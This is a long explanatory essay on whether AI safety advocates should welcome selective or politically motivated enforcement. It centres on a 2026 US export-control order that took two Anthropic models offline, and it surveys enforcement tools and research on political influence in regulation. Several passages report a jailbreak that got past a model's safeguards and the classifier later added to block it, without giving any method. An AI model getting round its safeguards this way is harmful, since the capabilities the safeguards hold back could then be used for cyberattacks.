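# Should AI safety advocates welcome selective or politically motivated enforcement against AI companies?

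## What selective and politically motivated enforcement means

Governments sometimes act against one AI company and leave similar companies alone, sometimes for political reasons. This is awkward for safety advocates, the people and groups who want AI development restrained or supervised to prevent serious harm. They have asked governments to intervene, but the intervention they get may be unfair, or may come from officials who are more concerned with the company than with the danger.

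The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its AI models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The order covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a less guarded version. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026).

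Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in *The Once and Future Fable* that the order went far beyond what safety advocates, with very rare exceptions, had dared to suggest even as an option. Some advocates were pleased with it, more were appalled, and a few said they couldn't tell yet. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly because people treated "selective", "political" and "unjustified" as the same complaint.

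### Merits, selectivity and motive

Selective enforcement means using a legal power against one company while leaving others in the same position alone. A charge of selectivity therefore needs a comparator, meaning another company whose conduct or product is similar enough that one would expect equal treatment. Whether the company deserved the enforcement is a separate question. A speeding driver has still broken the law even if the police officer let ten faster cars pass. Enforcement can therefore be selective or not, and deserved or not, which gives four combinations.

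| | Even-handed | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound on the merits** | Officials withdraw every model that fails a reasonable safety test. | Officials withdraw one model that fails the test and leave other failing models on the market. |
| **Unsound on the merits** | Officials withdraw every model that has some harmless flaw. | Officials withdraw one company's model over a harmless flaw that its rivals' models share. |

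The upper right cell makes the topic hard. The danger and the unfairness there are both real, and the natural remedy is to extend the action to the companies that escaped it. In the lower right cell, the natural remedy is to cancel the action. Two people can therefore both complain that the government singled out a company but want opposite remedies.

Enforcement is politically motivated if it would not have happened without the target's views, allegiances or conflict with officials. An official may dislike a company and enjoy acting against it, but the enforcement isn't politically motivated if a friendly company would have received the same order. A legislature angry at one developer could write a rule for all developers, which would be politically motivated but not selective. An agency can also be selective for ordinary reasons, such as having few staff or a tip about only one firm.

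A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. Pretext often accompanies political motive, but an official who announces that he is punishing a company for its opinions has the motive without the pretext. Pretext can also occur without political motive. A reader commenting on *The Once and Future Fable* guessed that the government was frightened by something it did not want to reveal and looked for a reason it could give. If this speculation were true, the June order would have been pretextual but still motivated by safety.

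Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" over Fable's vulnerabilities. David Sacks gave a fuller account, and Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude* takes him to be speaking for the administration. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

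Anthropic disputed the merits of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It reported that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. On this argument, either the capability is harmless and the order was unsound, or the capability is dangerous and the government left GPT-5.5 alone despite the same danger.

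Both halves depend on a fair comparison. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post its author offered with low confidence, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos 69% on expert cybersecurity tasks, a difference within the margin of error. But another commenter on Zvi's post worried that a weaker model may spot a flaw in a snippet it is given and still, unlike Mythos, be unable to search a whole codebase unaided. If so, GPT-5.5 is the wrong model to compare with Mythos, or at least hasn't been shown to be the right one.

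The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, neither endorsed nor opposed the order, but its *AISN #75* made the case for the upper row of the table. It points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily get round the safeguards, the risk could be as large as those that prompt governments to intervene in other technologies. It is not clear that they can, since Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

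### Setting priorities and singling out

Every regulator chooses its cases, because no agency has the staff to pursue every breach. An agency that waited until it could act against all offenders at once would seldom act. Enforcement also has to start with someone, and the June order was the first time the administration had made an AI company restrict access to a model, so it was bound to look selective when it was issued.

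Whether an enforcer is setting priorities or singling someone out depends on why it chose the target. A fire inspector who starts with crowded nightclubs has a reason related to fire risk, and could have published it beforehand. An inspector who starts with a nightclub because its owner backed the losing candidate for mayor is singling it out, even if the club's exits really are blocked. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the inspector would have started with a rival club that had the same blocked exits. Another is to see whether the inspector goes on to the next crowded club.

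By these standards, the June order looked bad at first and somewhat less bad later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that models with similar offensive abilities faced no export controls, only a voluntary scheme under which companies could submit models for testing 30 days before release. But within weeks the government had also made OpenAI limit the release of its GPT-5.6, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the order had at first looked purely punitive but in hindsight looked like the first use of that 30-day review. If Hammond is right, the order was clumsy priority-setting. But officials had published no criterion in advance, so outsiders had to infer one from the government's later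 conduct.

### The rule of law in working terms

The rule of law is a broad term in political philosophy, but five requirements are enough for judging enforcement: rules that companies can know beforehand, equal application of those rules, reasons for a decision, a hearing for the company, and review by someone other than the official who decided. Selective enforcement directly violates only the requirement of equal application. An order against every frontier developer at once, with no explanation and no appeal, would treat them equally but still fail most of the other requirements.

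The June order had little basis in known rules. Shortly before it, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models, and critics called the June controls licensing by another name, as Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also complains that the decision was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Dean W. Ball, who had written AI policy for the same administration, wrote in *Leviathan Waking* (2026) that he had no text to analyse and no policy to criticise, only two hostile parties contradicting each other.

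It is less clear whether Anthropic got a hearing. By Zvi's reconstruction, officials decided over about 90 minutes of phone calls, while the White House side spoke of begging the company for hours. An emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards, as when a health inspector closes a kitchen, and Zvi, despite his scorn, allowed that this might have been an emergency. But an emergency is a poor excuse for not giving reasons once the model is off. Giving reasons also helps safety, because if the developer and its competitors know what triggered the order, they can fix that fault in their next models. If they don't know, they may conclude that they should stay on good terms with officials.

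### What it can mean to welcome an action

"Should advocates welcome this?" runs together at least five things an advocate might do.

One way to welcome an enforcement action is to ask for it before it happens. Advocates who do this bear the most responsibility, because they can often foresee which officials will carry it out and against whom. Asking for a general power is different from asking for its use against a particular company, and most advocates who had asked for anything had asked for a general power.

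People can also *endorse* an action after it happens. Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel on AI risk, did this in *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*. In Zvi's paraphrase, Shapira wants such actions so much that he was glad of the precedent even if the execution was spiteful and stupid. Zvi disagreed because he thought bad things usually turn out to be bad.

A more guarded position is to *accept the result while rejecting the process*. Someone who holds it would keep the model off the market, or at least not campaign for its return, but would condemn how officials removed it. This is easy to confuse with accepting the *aim* while rejecting the action. Transformer's article, for example, accepts that a licensing regime might be necessary but says "this is no way to do it". It approves of government oversight in general, but not this instance of it.

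Advocates can also respond with *silence*, because they may have nothing useful to add or may not want to defend either party in a feud. Silence takes little effort, though officials can take it for consent. It differs from publicly withholding a verdict, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to halt AI escalation, did when he wrote (Zvi quotes him) that he couldn't yet tell whether the order would end up good or bad. He counted its selectivity against it, but credited it with weakening the belief that no government would ever dare tell AI companies what to do.

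Last, an advocate can *oppose* the action, in words or in court. An advocate who thinks the order was a mistake can still agree with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took it as evidence that a ban on superintelligence could also come without warning.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics will accuse an advocate who opposes such an action of hypocrisy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did so earlier in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when he wrote on Twitter that every single person who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out on security grounds, after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and against decisions to kill made by AI alone.

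Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has called for more oversight of AI for years, responded to Andreessen's charge in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He argued that the charge reduces a question with many dimensions to how much control the government has, when people also care what the government does with its control and why. In his example, someone who supports a fire chief's power to close streets can object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

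For the Pentagon dispute this seems to me a complete answer.

In that case the government was demanding fewer limits on the use of AI, which safety advocates had not called for. The June order is a harder case, because taking a possibly dangerous model off the market is close to what many of them had wanted. The government acted on a reported danger, but it left another model that may also be dangerous on the market, and it was feuding with the company whose model it removed.

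An objection to selective enforcement is more credible if the objector raised it before the enforcement began, as some did in this case. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a government power to block unsafe models, on the condition that it include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He had an obvious interest in that condition, but he didn't invent it in response to the order.

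Andreessen's "every single person" is also inaccurate about June, since Shapira had wanted government control and was happy to get it. Some people who had never wanted it objected on principle. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, both critics of Anthropic's regulatory strategy, called the intervention "nothing to celebrate", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. Critics also attacked Andreessen's consistency. Ball, whom Zvi quotes, accused him of cheering export controls because they fell on people he hated, while Techdirt complained that he had said nothing. Those accounts don't quite agree, but he doesn't object in either of them.

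Imprudence is a better charge than hypocrisy. A power to stop dangerous models belongs to whoever holds office, including people with grudges and people who don't understand jailbreaks. One reader replied to Zvi that if the government decides who gets the best AI, episodes like this will happen all the time, under any president. Wiblin's fire chief example doesn't answer that, because the reader's point is about whether to give the chief the power in the first place. Wiblin does grant, using a city's control of zoning as an example, that the process someone thinks best in general can produce harmful results in a particular case, and that they then have to weigh the two. Advocates have to do that weighing before they ask for the power, and count some selective and spiteful uses of it among the harms.

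## The legal tools for acting against one developer

US officials can act against a single AI developer in several ways, most of them older than the AI industry. How easily they can use a power to pursue a grudge depends on what they must prove before using it, and to whom.

| Tool | Who can start it | What they must show | Notice to the company | How fast it bites | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
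| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach a hostile country's military intelligence | None | On receipt | Commerce itself; courts on narrow grounds |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Secretary of Defense, or another agency head for that agency's purchases | A risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system through the supplier, and that milder measures won't do | None under the Pentagon's own statute; usually 30 days under the government-wide one, less in an emergency | Days or weeks | Federal courts, afterwards |
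| Merger review | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | That the deal may substantially lessen competition | The companies themselves report a large deal and wait | Delay at once, a ban only with a court order | A judge, before any ban |
| Antitrust suit | The same two agencies, state attorneys general or private parties | Monopoly power, and conduct that shuts rivals out | An investigation, then a complaint | Years | A judge, before any remedy |
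| State investigation | Any state's attorney general | For documents, little more than relevance to a possible breach; for penalties, the breach | The demand itself, with a deadline | Weeks for documents, months or years for penalties | State courts, sometimes federal ones |
| Informal request backed by a threat | Any official with some other power over the company | Nothing | None | As fast as the company gives in | Nobody, unless the company sues and proves coercion |

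Of these tools, antitrust law gives the company the most protection. The Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020, and the judge did not rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. An official with a grudge can start such a suit and make the company pay lawyers for years, but a judge will review the evidence before the company has to change its product. Merger review can do harm sooner, because officials can delay a deal for months by asking for more documents, and some deals fall through as a result.

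State attorneys general usually rely on consumer-protection laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. California's attorney general also enforces a 2025 state law on what frontier developers must disclose about safety. Attorneys general typically need a court order to take a product off the market, but they can demand documents on little more than a suspicion. Voters elect them in most states, so announcing an investigation may benefit them politically even if no case follows.

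The government can exclude a company from its supply chain without a judge's prior approval. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, the first time it had done so to an American business, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The designation barred the military from using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. It applied only to government business, so Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

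An informal request can reach further than that. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so, though no statute required it to. Two weeks earlier, it had seen what the Commerce Department could do. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). He meant the export-control letter, which is legally binding and can be used as quickly as a threat.

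### From release to shutdown

Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. Since April the company had been giving selected organisations an earlier Mythos model so they could find and patch holes in their own software. It began with 12 partners and added about 40 more. The administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan.

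*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, it first threatened export controls over this foreign access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, so officials were considering export controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason officials used them. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak.

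The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had permission to release Fable. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made a more modest claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that Anthropic had given notice several times and nobody had objected. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June, which introduced the voluntary 30-day testing scheme. This complaint looks weak, because Anthropic released Fable only a week after the order and agencies had until August to set up the scheme.

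Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a company with its own interests in the outcome, triggered the action. Its researchers tested Fable after the release, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five more companies, which Axios does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

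On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, rang Dario Amodei on President Trump's instructions. He said Anthropic had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing export controls was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In it, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

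Amodei called back that night after realising that he would have to take the models offline altogether. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 pm, both models were unavailable worldwide.

That exchange matters a good deal if the US official reported it correctly. On paper, Lutnick had restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. If he wanted the models off the market for everyone, he was using export controls to carry out a domestic recall, and no statute plainly gives the Commerce Department the power to recall AI models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export control was "very poorly suited" to officials' aims, since it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the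 models for cyber defence.

### What officials asked for

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, published the fullest version of the government's case the day after the shutdown. In the post, which Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that officials had made "a reasonable safety request" and were surprised that Anthropic was unwilling to cooperate. Amodei had told officials that the jailbreak wasn't serious, but Sacks thought it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. His account was secondhand. He opened the post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reproduces in part, by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true.

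Other officials supported him. According to Fortune (2026), senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort and that Bessent had directly told Amodei he was making a bad decision. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model.

In Anthropic's account, events moved much faster. The government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a threat to national security. Then, at 1 pm, a government caller told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and gave no further details. Amodei and his colleagues argued with officials at length, but only after officials had told them the controls were coming. A source close to the company said Anthropic never refused to resolve the issue.

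Even on Anthropic's timing, more than four hours passed between the first call and the letter, so both sides could honestly remember hours of talks. But there can't have been talks "early Friday" if the first call was at 1 pm, unless somebody at Anthropic took morning calls that its source didn't know about. Neither side has published a record that would settle the timing.

Whether Anthropic "refused" depends on which part of the request one means, fixing the jailbreak or withdrawing the model. Nobody could have made the fix in 90 minutes. The repair that eventually satisfied the government was a new safety classifier, an automated filter that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the company and the government took more than two weeks to get it approved. But Anthropic could have taken Fable down that afternoon, and it didn't until the letter came. In this sense Sacks is right that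 it refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, a voluntary pause of a few days would have done Anthropic much less harm than what followed, and a company that advertises its caution might have been expected to consider one. But it would have meant withdrawing a widely used product because of a phone call, with nothing in writing.

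The complaint about missing details is partly fair. Officials never put their evidence in writing, so Anthropic had to guess which report they were relying on. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic could hardly have argued in Friday's calls that the technique was simple and worked on other companies' models if it knew nothing about the threat. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She said the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained.

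The government says it did its own checking. Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. If it ran them before sending the letter, it had about a day to do so. The Center for AI Safety noted that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, so outsiders would have had trouble judging the results.

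### Whether using a model is an export

BIS normally controls exports through published rules and lists, so every company can know in advance what needs a licence. But it can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. A BIS regulation allows this where there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

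Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But the breadth of Lutnick's letter had no precedent. He named no suspect customer and required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, although the clause he cited concerns a short list of countries. He also didn't need other departments to agree. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by State, Defense and Energy that a licence application gets.

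The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who hands controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in Texas, for example, is treated as having exported them to China. This had a perverse result for Anthropic. As Rozenshtein (2026) anticipated in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, such a control could keep foreign employees away from the model whose problems the government wanted them to fix.

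Both kinds of export require something controlled to pass to the foreigner, and it isn't obvious that this happens when a customer uses Fable. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export, but Fable's customers never receive them. Customers send questions over the internet to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back text.

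BIS had said for years that remote access to cloud software falls outside export controls as long as no technology or source code is transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on the BIS website. In January the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about an existing power.

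One of the government's two possible replies relies on distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so Commerce could argue that enough access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can, slowly and with difficulty, turn the object code that a computer runs back into something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule leaves object code out. The paper argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't turn a chat with a model into a controlled release.

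The other, stronger reply is that the export is the model's answer, which certainly reaches the user. Rozenshtein sets out this reading, which relies on the regulations' definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. This would justify banning some answers. To justify banning every foreigner from every use of the model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed on 12 June. Commerce didn't make this argument in the letter. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs.

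This may be why lawyers' opinions differ so much. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" and contrasted it with the Pentagon's "legally dubious" designation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said the letter itself was on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown calls Commerce's reading novel but grants that public reports of the models' capabilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. That factual basis doesn't make the legal theory sound, though.

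Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the export regulations don't cover software that its owner has already disseminated widely, and Fable was on sale to the public. But this argument is in tension with the first one. If customers never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic can't easily claim to have disseminated it to them.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised the procedural doubts with Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Besides the military-intelligence clause, Lutnick had invoked a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that section, and on what basis it claimed it could skip that process. They also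 asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what criteria it would use to rescind the order, and who in the administration would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

No court has answered these questions. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the review that courts apply to other agency decisions, so a challenger has to make a broader argument, such as that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, argued this in a suit filed on 23 June that asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. An order that lasts less than three weeks can end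 long before a judge reaches the merits, so Commerce can still rely on the same legal theory in another letter.

### How the controls ended

With no judge involved, Anthropic had to persuade the officials who had issued the order. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. When asked later that week whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, Trump told Axios (2026), "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He added that Amodei had responded "very responsibly". Axios published his comments on 19 June, and the controls on Fable stayed in force for another eleven days.

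The delay may have been about safety rather than spite. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, and that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and made it do more. If that is accurate, the order improved the safeguards, which a safety advocate should count in its favour. However, the improved filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

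On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the cutoff he had imposed two weeks earlier. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained under the controls. The less guarded model came back first, which makes sense if the protection comes from vetting users. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He didn't say what the protocols were, and he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

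Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale around the world on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI sending Anthropic back to do more work, though CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still wanted a gap closed. If CAISI did think so well of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weaker. The public has only Anthropic's word that CAISI praised the safeguards and an anonymous official's word that it asked for more work.

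Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. Many safety advocates would like every developer to do these things. Anthropic presented the promises partly as an extension of nearly two years of work with the government, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the order. In the same post, the company asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

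On 1 July the export controls were no longer in force, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It was still coordinating with the government over when its other partners, in the US and abroad, could regain access.

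## Whether political motive picks the riskiest companies

An unfair action can still remove a serious danger if it happens to fall on the most dangerous developer. Suppose four developers pose risks of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and officials will stop only one. A competent regulator would stop the developer with a risk of 10. A lottery would remove a risk of 4 on average. Officials who choose by friendship or grudge do no better than the lottery if their preferences are unrelated to risk, and they do worse if they are friends with the riskiest developer. If they exempt that developer and choose at random among the others, the average risk removed falls to 2.

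More generally, if officials pick one of *n* companies, the expected risk of their target is *r̄* + *n* × Cov(*p*, *r*), where *r̄* is the companies' average risk and the covariance measures how far a company's chance of being picked, *p*, rises with its risk, *r*. Political selection picks riskier companies on average than random selection only if the covariance is positive, for instance because reckless companies also tend to offend officials. Nobody has measured this for AI, but researchers have measured something similar for accounting fraud and mergers.

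### What political connections buy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the accounts of American listed companies. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, examined whether political spending protects these companies from SEC enforcement. She compared their lobbying and their contributions to candidates through political action committees with a database of SEC actions over misleading accounts. Her data on contributions ran from 1980 to 2006, and her lobbying data began in 1998. Companies with long-standing connections were less likely to face an SEC action, and those that did face one got lower penalties. Contributions to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC were associated with the largest reductions. The sums were small, with a contributing company giving about $40,000 a year on average, spread over 32 candidates.

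This is a correlation, and politically active companies may face fewer actions because they employ better accountants and break fewer rules. That explains their lower penalties less well. If the SEC pursued connected companies only over their worst offences, their penalties would probably be higher. But better lawyers could also explain the lower penalties.

Merger review avoids part of this problem, because officials must review every deal above a certain size. Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust*, still concluded that companies got more favourable reviews if their local members of Congress sat on the committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. An earlier version of the study, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), covers 1,013 mergers between 1998 and 2010. For each company, the researchers added up the years that its senators and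 its representative had served on the two judiciary committees. Officials cleared 479 of the mergers early and 480 later without conditions, imposed conditions on 48, and went to court to block six.

The effects showed up among the 547 mergers that were most likely to reduce competition. For these, one standard deviation more seniority on the buyer's side went with a 12.1% higher chance of early clearance and a review about six days shorter. More seniority on the target's side went with an 8.1% lower chance and a review almost four days longer. (A later passage in the 2017 paper, which ProMarket (2017) quotes, gives the early-clearance effects the other way round, but that doesn't fit the paper's own regression.)

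The researchers also examined committee members' departures that had nothing to do with the merger, and again found evidence of political influence. When they repeated the analysis with powerful committees that had no authority over antitrust, the effect disappeared, so it is hard to attribute the result to a general advantage of companies in well-represented states.

Mehta and colleagues found no effect among mergers that posed little threat to competition. Companies with harmless mergers don't need help from a committee member. The worry is that if AI enforcement works the same way, political protection will matter most to developers whose products give officials a good reason to act, and riskier companies could well be less likely to face enforcement.

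Influence could also make a review harsher. Having a senior local politician was associated with a longer review and more obstacles when the target of a takeover was resisting it, and with a shorter, easier review when the target wanted the deal. This looks more like politicians helping a local company than protecting consumers or voters who feared for their jobs. So an intervention that looks tough can be a favour to somebody. But the average effects were a matter of days, and the study included only six attempted blocks, too few to show much about whether politics stops mergers outright.

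Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company about its published reports. Politically connected companies got more of these reviews, which covered more issues and involved more senior staff. They took this as evidence against the idea that companies have captured the agency. This fits Correia's result if connections do little to stop officials from asking questions but make them more reluctant to punish.

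Enforcement can also make companies more politically active. Steel, in *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, compared companies' lobbying spending before and after the SEC began investigating them, and found that an investigation raised it by about 32%. He got similar results when he used differences in enforcement caused by the SEC's industry-wide sweeps and regional backlogs, which a company's own lobbying wouldn't explain. About half of the investigations involved companies that lobbied, more than double the rate among companies in general. The increase in lobbying after an investigation would by itself make connected companies look like frequent targets. Correia found the opposite, so this increase can't easily explain her result.

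These researchers compared averages, which can't show whether politics decided any one case, and none of them observed a motive. A senator who asks antitrust officials to look again at a merger may be returning a donor's favor or worrying about a factory in his state. Mehta and colleagues' 2020 version includes voters' interests and ideology among the channels of influence, alongside special interests. These studies also measure how allies in office help a company, so they are much weaker evidence about how a hostile president treats one.

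### Cases that officials settled or dropped

The clearest evidence of motive is a telephone call that President Nixon's taping system recorded. In 1969 the Justice Department sued over three acquisitions by International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a conglomerate that was buying companies in many unrelated industries. The department lost one of the cases in a lower court and prepared to appeal to the Supreme Court. On 19 April 1971 Nixon called Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, and ordered him to drop the appeal.

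Nixon had told his aides that he didn't know whether ITT was good or bad. He disliked the antitrust division's campaign against conglomerates and wanted it to stop. His objection may have been sincere, and many lawyers thought the division's theory was weak, but he wasn't weighing the harm ITT might do. He withdrew the order two days later, after the attorney general warned him of the political damage. That summer the department settled all three cases and let ITT keep the biggest acquisition, Hartford Fire Insurance, in return for selling other businesses. Around the same time, an ITT subsidiary pledged money towards the next Republican convention. Investigators never proved that the pledge had bought the settlement.

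Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to check that an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The act came back into the news in 2025 over a case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). In January the Justice Department sued to stop HPE buying Juniper Networks for about $14 billion, arguing that the deal would leave HPE and Cisco with more than 70% of the American market for large organisations' wireless networks. The department settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE had to sell a line of equipment for small businesses and license some of Juniper's software.

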